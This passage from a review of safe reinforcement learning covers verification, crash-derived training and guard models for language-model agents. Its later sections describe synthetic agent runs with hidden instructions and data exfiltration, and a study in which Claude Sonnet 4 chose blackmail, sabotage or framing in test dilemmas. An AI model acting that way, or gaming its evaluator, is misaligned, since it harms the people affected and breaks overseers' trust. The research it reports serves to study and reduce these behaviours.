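Some failures are so rare that simulation is unlikely to find them. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The policy scored close to the maximum on average but failed from 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 0.01% chance of including one of those states.

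VESPA uses formal verification, which follows all the starting states at once instead of sampling them. Its policies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of tests, such as whether the pole is leaning more than two degrees to the right. States that follow the same path through the tree form a box, and the policy takes the same action for all of them, which makes it possible to calculate the policy's effect on a whole region of states. In CartPole, a state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. A state is unsafe if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its permitted area.

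1. **Verify.** Start with a box that contains every permitted starting state. Cut it into pieces wherever the tree would choose a different action, and compute where each piece will be one step later. Repeat for 200 steps, or until part of a piece is unsafe.
2. **Trace back.** Take the unsafe part and use the record of actions to work out where it was ten steps earlier. Training from the violation itself would be useless, because by then it is too late to recover.
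3. **Fine-tune.** Continue reinforcement learning, with half the runs starting in these earlier regions and half in the usual starting states. A run that becomes unsafe ends with a penalty of 100 points.
4. **Verify again.** Keep the new tree if the proof of its safety covers at least as many steps as before, and repeat.

The computed boxes are slightly larger than the true sets of states. A proof of safety is therefore reliable, but a reported violation may be a false alarm.

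König and colleagues compared VESPA with the same loop without counterexamples, where every run started from the usual states. They ran each version 48 times on CartPole and 60 times on MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

| | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
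| CartPole: average score, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar: runs that ended with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar: average score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, two rounds with counterexamples achieved as much as ten rounds without them. Each round takes 100,000 simulated steps and about three minutes of verification, so the counterexamples saved roughly 800,000 steps and 24 minutes of verification. That saving is small compared with the 50 million steps of the original training, but it would matter more for a policy that takes a lot of computation to run.

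The verifier did not prove any of the CartPole policies safe for all 200 steps. It ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs that used counterexamples, so the policies may be safer than the proofs show. Their scores also fell, and training on counterexamples probably caused most of the drop. König and colleagues suggest the scores fell because fine-tuning runs stopped at 200 steps while the score counts up to 500, but the comparison runs had the same limit and lost much less.

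In MountainCar, a policy counts as "safe" if it reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every starting position, so a violation only means arriving late. The advantage of counterexamples on this task is uncertain. In 15 of the 60 matched pairs of runs, only one version ended with a proof, and in 11 of those it was the version with counterexamples. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The CartPole evidence is stronger. After three rounds, the version with counterexamples was ahead in 26 of 48 pairs and behind in 5.

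VESPA needs the machine's equations, so engineers who can use it could also compute unsafe pairs in advance. With 100 values for each of its four state variables, CartPole has 100 million states and 200 million pairs. At a billion pairs a second, each backward pass over the grid would take a fifth of a second. The result would show roughly where recovery stops being possible, whereas König and colleagues had to choose how far to trace back by trying several values. The calculation can't show which dangerous states a particular tree reaches. The two methods could be compared by training one tree on the computed pairs and another on counterexamples, but König and colleagues compared counterexamples only with the usual starting states.

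*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) does without equations and accepts a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. Its method uses 1,000 sampled runs of a policy to estimate two boundaries of the safe region, one strict and one generous. It then trains the policy further on starting states that tend to lead into the zone between the boundaries, where the policy's safety is uncertain. On CartPole, 100,000 extra episodes of this training narrowed the estimated range for the probability of a violation from 21–48% to 10–15%, while the same number of ordinary training episodes left it at 21–43%. Targeting uncertain states clearly made better use of the episodes, but a policy that may fail one run in ten is still far from safe.

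### Learning more from each accident

When a policy fails, engineers still need to find out what it should have done. DAgger gets the answer from an expert, and the bound on its total error grows in proportion to the number of steps T, instead of T² as with plain cloning. Li, Wolinski and Lin (2019), in *ADAPS*, write the bound as

J ≤ T·ε_min + T·ε_regret + O(f/N),

where J is the policy's total cost, N is the number of rounds of testing and training, and f depends on T and the largest possible loss. The first error, ε_min, is the average error of the best available policy on all the data collected. The second, ε_regret, measures how much worse the policies used along the way were. With a suitable training method, the last two terms shrink towards zero as N grows. If ε_min is 1%, the bound for a 100-step run approaches one mistake.

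For a driverless car, however, each round may involve an accident. Li and colleagues designed ADAPS to get more training data from each accident. The policy drives in a three-dimensional simulator until it crashes. A second program recreates the accident in two dimensions and finds the last moment at which a collision-avoidance algorithm could still have prevented it. The program computes safe paths from that moment and earlier ones. It then places the car at many positions and angles on and around these paths, records camera images, and labels them with the correct steering angle or as "safe" or "dangerous".

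ADAPS combines testing with analytic generation. The policy's crash determines which situation to study, but a model and a planning algorithm supply the labels. One crash on a straight road yielded 74 safe paths and about 67,000 labelled images.

The car hit an obstacle on the straight road in all 50 tests before this training and in none of the 50 afterwards. But it still hit an obstacle on a curved road every time, until Li and colleagues analysed a crash there too. Training on images from the straight road apparently didn't help the car avoid obstacles on a curve.

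Li and colleagues say that ADAPS needs fewer rounds than DAgger. But they compared the amount of data collected per round, which was up to 212 times larger for ADAPS, not the number of rounds needed to reach a given level of safety. They also prove that one part of the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KN), where K is the number of paths collected per round. With 200 times as many paths, that part would be about 14 times smaller. However, the proof treats the paths as independent samples, and 74 ways around the same obstacle are not independent. The failure on the curved road is what we would expect if most of the extra data were redundant.

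### Marking dangers before learning starts

An experiment in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* tested whether labels supplied beforehand can replace some of the failures a learner would otherwise learn from. A simulated car had to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and it "died" after spending 25 steps in them. Normally, the only safety information the learner received was whether the car had died. Here, the learner was first given 1,000 transitions (as much data as two full episodes), each marked safe or unsafe according to whether the car was inside a trap.

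The method with a safety critic then had markedly fewer failures during training, and the other methods improved too. The paper presents these results only as graphs, so the improvement is hard to quantify. The labels also contained better information than the learner usually received, because they marked every step in a trap, not just the death at the end. The benefit may therefore have come as much from the earlier warning as from the extra data.

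The researchers call this kind of marking "not cheap", so they used few examples. In this maze, a program that knows where the traps are could mark any number of transitions with almost no effort. A person would be needed only if the danger were harder to define.

### How many failures a learner needs

The same paper points out that a learner can't avoid every failure if its only information about danger is a signal that it has failed. In the drifting boat example, 15 of the river's 27 unsafe pairs lead straight into the five-square barrier, which gives an idea of how many failures prior knowledge can prevent.

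Suppose the boat survives its crashes, records every result and starts with no information about its actions or the barrier. To discover every unsafe pair by experience, it has to crash 15 times, once for each pair that leads into the barrier. The other 12 pairs require no extra crashes, because the boat can try them on the way to the 15. If it starts with a model of how its actions move it, it needs only five crashes, one for each barrier square. If it also has the barrier's location, it doesn't need to crash at all. Finding one safe route instead of a complete map could take fewer crashes.

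Random outcomes make learning slower. If an unsafe action causes damage only 1% of the time, a learner will have to take it 100 times on average to see any damage. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), Castellano and colleagues treat any action that could cause damage as unsafe, so one instance of damage is enough to rule it out for good. They prove that a learner that explores enough can identify all the unsafe pairs in a finite expected number of steps, if there are finitely many states and actions.

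*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* gives an upper bound on the failures of one algorithm, rather than a minimum for all learners. The algorithm allows some probability of failure and gradually lowers it. After T steps, the total number of failures grows no faster than √(|S|·|A|·T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Training four times as long therefore at most doubles the bound, and failures become rarer as training continues.

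These results assume that the learner can carry on after a failure. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider what happens when it can't. They prove that an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in every computable environment will, with probability 1, be destroyed or incapacitated, because it can never stop trying new things and one of them eventually destroys or disables it. The proof assumes that the environment never becomes so good that the agent has nothing left to gain from exploring. Few engineers need a robot that would be optimal in every possible world, so the theorem doesn't rule out safe learning in a factory, but it shows that safe learning depends on some prior knowledge or outside help. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores by deferring to a mentor.

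### Comparing the costs

The table compares the benefits and drawbacks of the approaches in five categories. Measured results are in italics, and the other entries follow from how the methods work.

| | Generating pairs in advance | Search or adversary in a simulator | Verification with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling labour | A rule or a person's judgement, plus equations or a learned model | A simulator and a definition of failure; an adversary also needs limits on its behaviour | Equations, a rule and a policy simple enough to analyse |
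| Computation | Small for a few variables, but grids grow exponentially | Up to 320 simulations per ship scenario; *20 to 86 hours of simulated driving before the first crash* | *About 3 minutes per check on CartPole and 23 seconds on MountainCar* |
| Harm incurred | None, unless the model needs recordings of accidents | None | None |
| Coverage | Everything the rule and model cover, including states the policy never reaches | Only the failures that the search finds | Every failure up to a set number of steps; *on CartPole, memory usually ran out before step 200* |
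| Reuse when the policy changes | Pairs that are unsafe for every policy stay unsafe | Engineers must search again, though old failures can serve as a first test | Engineers must verify again |

The labour entries are the least certain, because experiments rarely measure the time engineers spend writing rules and building models. The closest figure is for ReQueST, where contractors spent 170 hours exploring one simulated arena and labelling imagined scenes.

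Testing in a simulator hurts nobody, so generating pairs in advance avoids harm only when engineers have no good simulator and would otherwise have to let the machine fail in the real world. Neither approach helps much with hazards that nobody has thought of, since a search for unsafe pairs also needs a definition of failure.

Reuse is the best argument for paying the cost up front. Let A be the cost of generating the pairs and D the cost of one round of testing and retraining. Suppose a policy needs *n* rounds to become safe enough without the pairs and *m* rounds with them, and that engineers will train *v* versions of it. Generating the pairs saves money if

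A < v·(n − m)·D.

This formula omits the final test before deployment because engineers have to run it either way. If the pairs save three rounds per version and a company trains 20 versions, producing them is worthwhile as long as it takes no more resources than 60 rounds of testing. For CartPole, 60 rounds would mean about three hours of verification and six million simulated steps, which would not justify much of an engineer's time. For a car that needs days on a test track in each round, the same saving would justify a large modelling effort.

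No experiment discussed here measures *n* − *m*, because none compares analytic generation with testing at an equal budget. Prashant and Easwaran gave several methods the same number of episodes, but all of those methods found dangers by running policies. VESPA's experiment compared counterexamples with ordinary training. The seeding experiment compared labels with no labels, and didn't count the work of producing the labels.

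The sixth premise is therefore unproven as a general claim. It is most likely to hold when the rule is simple, the equations are already known, the state has few variables and engineers expect to retrain the policy many times. It probably fails when engineers would have to build a model for the purpose, or when they already have a fast simulator and the policy's failures come from unusual behavior particular to it, as with the car that sped up behind a braking one. Even where the premise holds, generating examples in advance only reduces the number of rounds of testing, because someone still has to check the finished policy.

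## Language-model agents trained on written dangerous situations

A language-model agent is a chatbot-style model that can also operate software, for example to search contacts, edit files or make payments. It is also a control policy, whose state is the text of the user's request and everything the agent has done and seen so far. Its action is a tool call, which is a command to a program. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The agent searches the user's contacts and finds a coworker, a classmate and a gym trainer with that name. It guesses that the user means the coworker and sends the money. The text before the payment and the payment call form an unsafe pair. Pairing the same text with a question to the user about which Zhang Wei to pay would make a recovery example.

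No equation defines this pair as unsafe. The same tool call would have been fine if the search had found only one Zhang Wei. Researchers therefore replace the constraint with a taxonomy, a list of risks sorted by type, and the dynamics with a language model that writes what happens. PROCO used a language model only to write a cost function, whereas here language models write the situation, the action and the result, and often judge the result.

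Researchers use some of this data to train a *guard model*, a separate model that reads an agent's run and flags danger. They use other data to train the agent itself. Only the second use tests the premise that dangerous examples make a policy safer, but most work so far is on guard models.

### Writing a dangerous run to order

AgentDoG's taxonomy has eight sources of risk, 14 ways for an agent to fail and 10 kinds of harm, which gives 1,120 combinations. The pipeline that generates its training data works like this:

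1. Draw a source, a failure and a harm at random, such as instructions hidden in a document, trusting a tool's output without checking it, and financial loss. Decide whether the agent will fall for the danger, and draw some tools from a library of about 10,000.
2. Have a planning model design a task that fits, list its steps and mark the step where the danger appears.
3. Have other models write the user's request, the agent's tool calls and the tools' replies. In a safe run, the agent notices the danger and deals with it. In an unsafe run, it carries on.
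4. Check the format with a program, and use a language model to check that the run shows the planned source, failure and harm. About 52% of runs pass.

Here the label comes first and the models write a run to match it, whereas the drifting-boat calculation started with states and then labeled them. This makes examples of rare dangers as easy to produce as examples of common ones, but the accuracy of the labels depends on how well the runs are written and checked.

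The researchers used more than 100,000 runs to train guards. After training, a small guard with four billion parameters classified 92.8% of runs correctly, up from 61.6%, on ATBench, a benchmark the researchers had built with the same pipeline but different tools. On two benchmarks from other groups, its accuracy rose from 68.4% to 91.8% and from 60.9% to 80.4%, so it had learned more than patterns specific to that pipeline. A version trained to diagnose unsafe runs identified the right source of risk 82% of the time but the right failure only 32% of the time, so it would be a poor source of advice on what the agent should have done differently.

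Four months later, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) expanded the taxonomy because coding agents and agents that remember earlier sessions had introduced new risks, such as skipping an approval step. Here too, written lists of dangers are incomplete, and they go out of date quickly. On a new version of ATBench, the original guard's accuracy was 64.0%. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 60% of the safe runs, compared with about 10% on the old version. The outdated taxonomy can't explain the whole drop, because the new test was also harder for some other models, including GPT-5.2, which fell from 90% to 69%. The best new guard of the same size reached 78.4% after training on only about 1,000 runs, which the researchers selected by estimating how much each would improve the guard's judgement.

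Even a complete taxonomy wouldn't settle every label. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RePolicy* that an action allowed in a personal workspace may need approval in a shared one. Their guard picks the relevant rules from a library, then judges the run by them. They scored guards on six benchmarks by a measure combining how many unsafe runs a guard catches with how often its warnings are right. RePolicy averaged 88.2 out of 100, AgentDoG 79.7 and RePolicy's untrained base model 58.5. A version of RePolicy trained without choosing rules still averaged 85.8, so most of the improvement over the base model came from the 20,000 synthetic training runs. But on OpenAgentSafety, one of the six benchmarks, AgentDoG scored 49.0 and none of the 19 outside systems scored above 60.2.

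### Adding danger to a harmless run

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, describe AuraGen, which starts from a harmless run and inserts a labelled risk. Suppose an agent has to open a sales report, attach it to an email and send it to a manager. AuraGen has four ways to spoil this plan:

- change one step, so that the email goes to a public mailing list;
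- replace several steps in a row, so that the agent collects customers' details and attaches those instead;
- abandon the task partway, so that the agent opens the report and then starts deleting files;
- take a harmful detour but keep the original ending, so that the agent copies the report to an outside server and then emails the manager as planned.

The last kind tests whether a guard judges a run by more than its successful result. Changing one step can make later steps implausible, so another model scores each run on five criteria, including whether the steps still follow from one another. A filter then discards low-scoring runs.

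The harmless and spoiled runs share a task, so a guard can't separate them by topic alone. Dream2Fix used the same idea when it altered successful robot recordings. The examples in *StepGuard* (2026) are the closest to the unsafe pairs used in robotics. *StepGuard* writes a safe and an unsafe continuation of the same beginning and labels every action, whereas AgentDoG labels whole runs.

Huang and colleagues used AuraGen's data to train Safiron, a guard that checks an agent's plan before the agent acts. They trained it first on labelled examples and then with reinforcement learning, giving full reward for a correct answer and half for detecting a risk but putting it in the wrong category. Training became unstable when the second stage used only examples the guard had got wrong, so they mixed in examples it had got right.

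Inserted risks may be easier to recognise than real ones. In *DRAFT*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found safe and unsafe runs harder to separate in two human-labelled datasets than in AuraGen's fully synthetic data.

### Training the agent

*SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoSafe, which changes the agent's own behaviour. Given a set of tools and one of ten harmful outcomes, such as a privacy breach, a language model writes a user request that could lead to that outcome. An agent then works on the request while another model simulates the software. When an evaluator model judges the agent's next action unsafe, the pipeline saves the text up to that point. Another model explains what was wrong, and the agent tries again until the evaluator accepts its action. AutoSafe then trains the agent to take the accepted action in the saved situation.

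The training data therefore consists of recovery examples, and the unsafe actions are used only to find them. AutoSafe also relies partly on discovery by testing, because an agent has to fail before there is a recovery example to save. ADAPS combined the two approaches in a similar way for cars.

Zhou and colleagues trained four open models this way. On 50 scenarios adapted from an existing benchmark, the models acted safely in 20–36% of cases before training and 58–78% after. On 32 risky terminal commands that people had collected by working with real systems, the share rose from 28–47% to 59–72%. The agents also completed more of their tasks, so they weren't simply refusing to act. Each training example took a minute to generate and cost about 10 cents. At the wages the paper quotes, having a person write one would take 18 minutes and cost $6 to $7.50.

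The starting scores are low partly because the researchers built the benchmark scenarios from runs in which another model had acted unsafely. A more serious problem is that they used GPT-4o as the evaluator both when collecting the training answers and when scoring the agents, so an agent could raise its score by learning what GPT-4o rates highly. GPT-4o agreed with human judges somewhat less than the judges agreed with one another (0.51 compared with 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

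Guards can also help train agents. AgentDoG 1.5 can filter an agent's demonstrations or supply the reward for reinforcement learning in simulated software environments. An ordinary eight-core machine can run more than 10,000 of these environments at once.

### Learning from what happens afterwards

Instead of asking a model whether an action looks dangerous, researchers can let the agent act in a simulator and measure the result. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, did this with a guard called ReGuard, a language model with one billion parameters. In one test, a language model steers a car using only a written description of its position, heading and distance to obstacles. The simulator knows the car's true state *s* and measures the margin ℓ(s), the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. ReGuard learns a score for each text *z* and action *a* from

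Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s′) + γ·min( ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) ),

where s′ and z′ are the next state and its description. This is almost PROCO's update with the sign reversed, so the no-escape rule works on text as well. A low score triggers an intervention, and the action with the highest score is the recovery. Most guards can only block an action, which doesn't help a car that is heading for an obstacle.

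A shopping test shows why looking ahead matters even for software, because removing a cheap item can seem harmless but make the budget impossible to meet. An agent has a cart of seven items worth $469.89 and a budget of $50, and can remove five items before checkout. In one run, an untrained model removed items worth $68.50 and $23.95, and could still have met the budget. It then removed one worth $14.47, after which the lowest total it could reach with its two remaining removals was $50.99. ReGuard met the budget from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the model it was trained from. GPT-4o also managed seven without special training.

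The driving test separates the quality of the labels from the way the model learns from them. Each model steered the car throughout.

| Source of the training signal | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Measured outcomes (ReGuard) | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Labels from a policy that knows the car's true state | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Labels from a language model acting as judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| No special training (GPT-5 with minimal reasoning) | 39.5% | 59.4% |

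Labels for single actions worked slightly better than measured outcomes when they came from a policy that knew the true state, but much worse when a language model guessed them. This is a reason to compute labels when the state is known, and to be cautious about pipelines in which language models do all the labelling. However, judging steering from a description is especially hard for a language model because it requires geometry. Language models may be much better at recognising that an email contains a password.

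Pandya and colleagues also tested a guard trained only to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. Even when they paired it with the recovery policy in the table's second row, the car's success rate barely improved, because the guard intervened too late. ReGuard itself detected only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail. It also needs a simulator that measures harm correctly, and one may not exist for privacy breaches or damaged reputations.

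### Practising for the test

Zhou and colleagues tested whether AutoSafe's training generalized to new dangers by leaving two of the ten types of harm out of the training data. The agents did only 2 to 4 percentage points worse on those types than agents trained on all ten. But the pipeline that wrote the training scenarios also wrote the test scenarios, and the same evaluator scored them.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding check at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. They then had Claude write thousands of similar dilemmas, kept only responses in which the model behaved well, and trained on those. The amounts below are in tokens, which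 are words or pieces of words.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour, in situations very like the test, had surprisingly little effect. The researchers produced a second, better set of responses by instructing the model to care about honesty, rules and human oversight, then removed the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets, but it was more likely to explain why in the second.

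In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and Claude, which has no tools and nothing to gain, only helps them think it through. This data still matched the best result with 1/28 as many tokens. The data's quality mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and without that rewriting the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

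The difference was clearer in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like these. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test can hide a problem without fixing it.

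Other training data that didn't resemble the test also helped. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations made training work faster, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests. All of these experiments used one company's models, and the audits covered a limited set of situations.

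### What carries over to physical machines

The warning about near-copies also applies to cars and robots. What ADAPS's car learned on a straight road, for example, didn't help it on a curve. Engineers who train a policy on generated unsafe pairs should therefore test it on kinds of danger that their generator doesn't produce, because new examples from the same generator can't test what it leaves out.

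The benefit of reasons is less likely to transfer to control policies. Claude had learned from a vast amount of human writing, and in one transcript it wrote that its plan could count as blackmail, then went ahead. Training changed how it weighed an option it already understood. A network that turns distance readings into steering has no such knowledge, and its failures usually come from errors in estimating distance or speed. The closest equivalent to a reason might be a more informative label, such as how many metres past the wall the car would need to stop. Robot models that follow written instructions, such as π0.5, might benefit from explanations, but none of these experiments tested that.

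Another advantage of physical control over most text agents is that engineers can check a label against a measurement. Where they have reliable equations, they have little reason to let a language model guess whether a car can stop in time. Written scenarios seem more useful for dangers the equations leave out, such as driving into an empty lane that is closed for construction.
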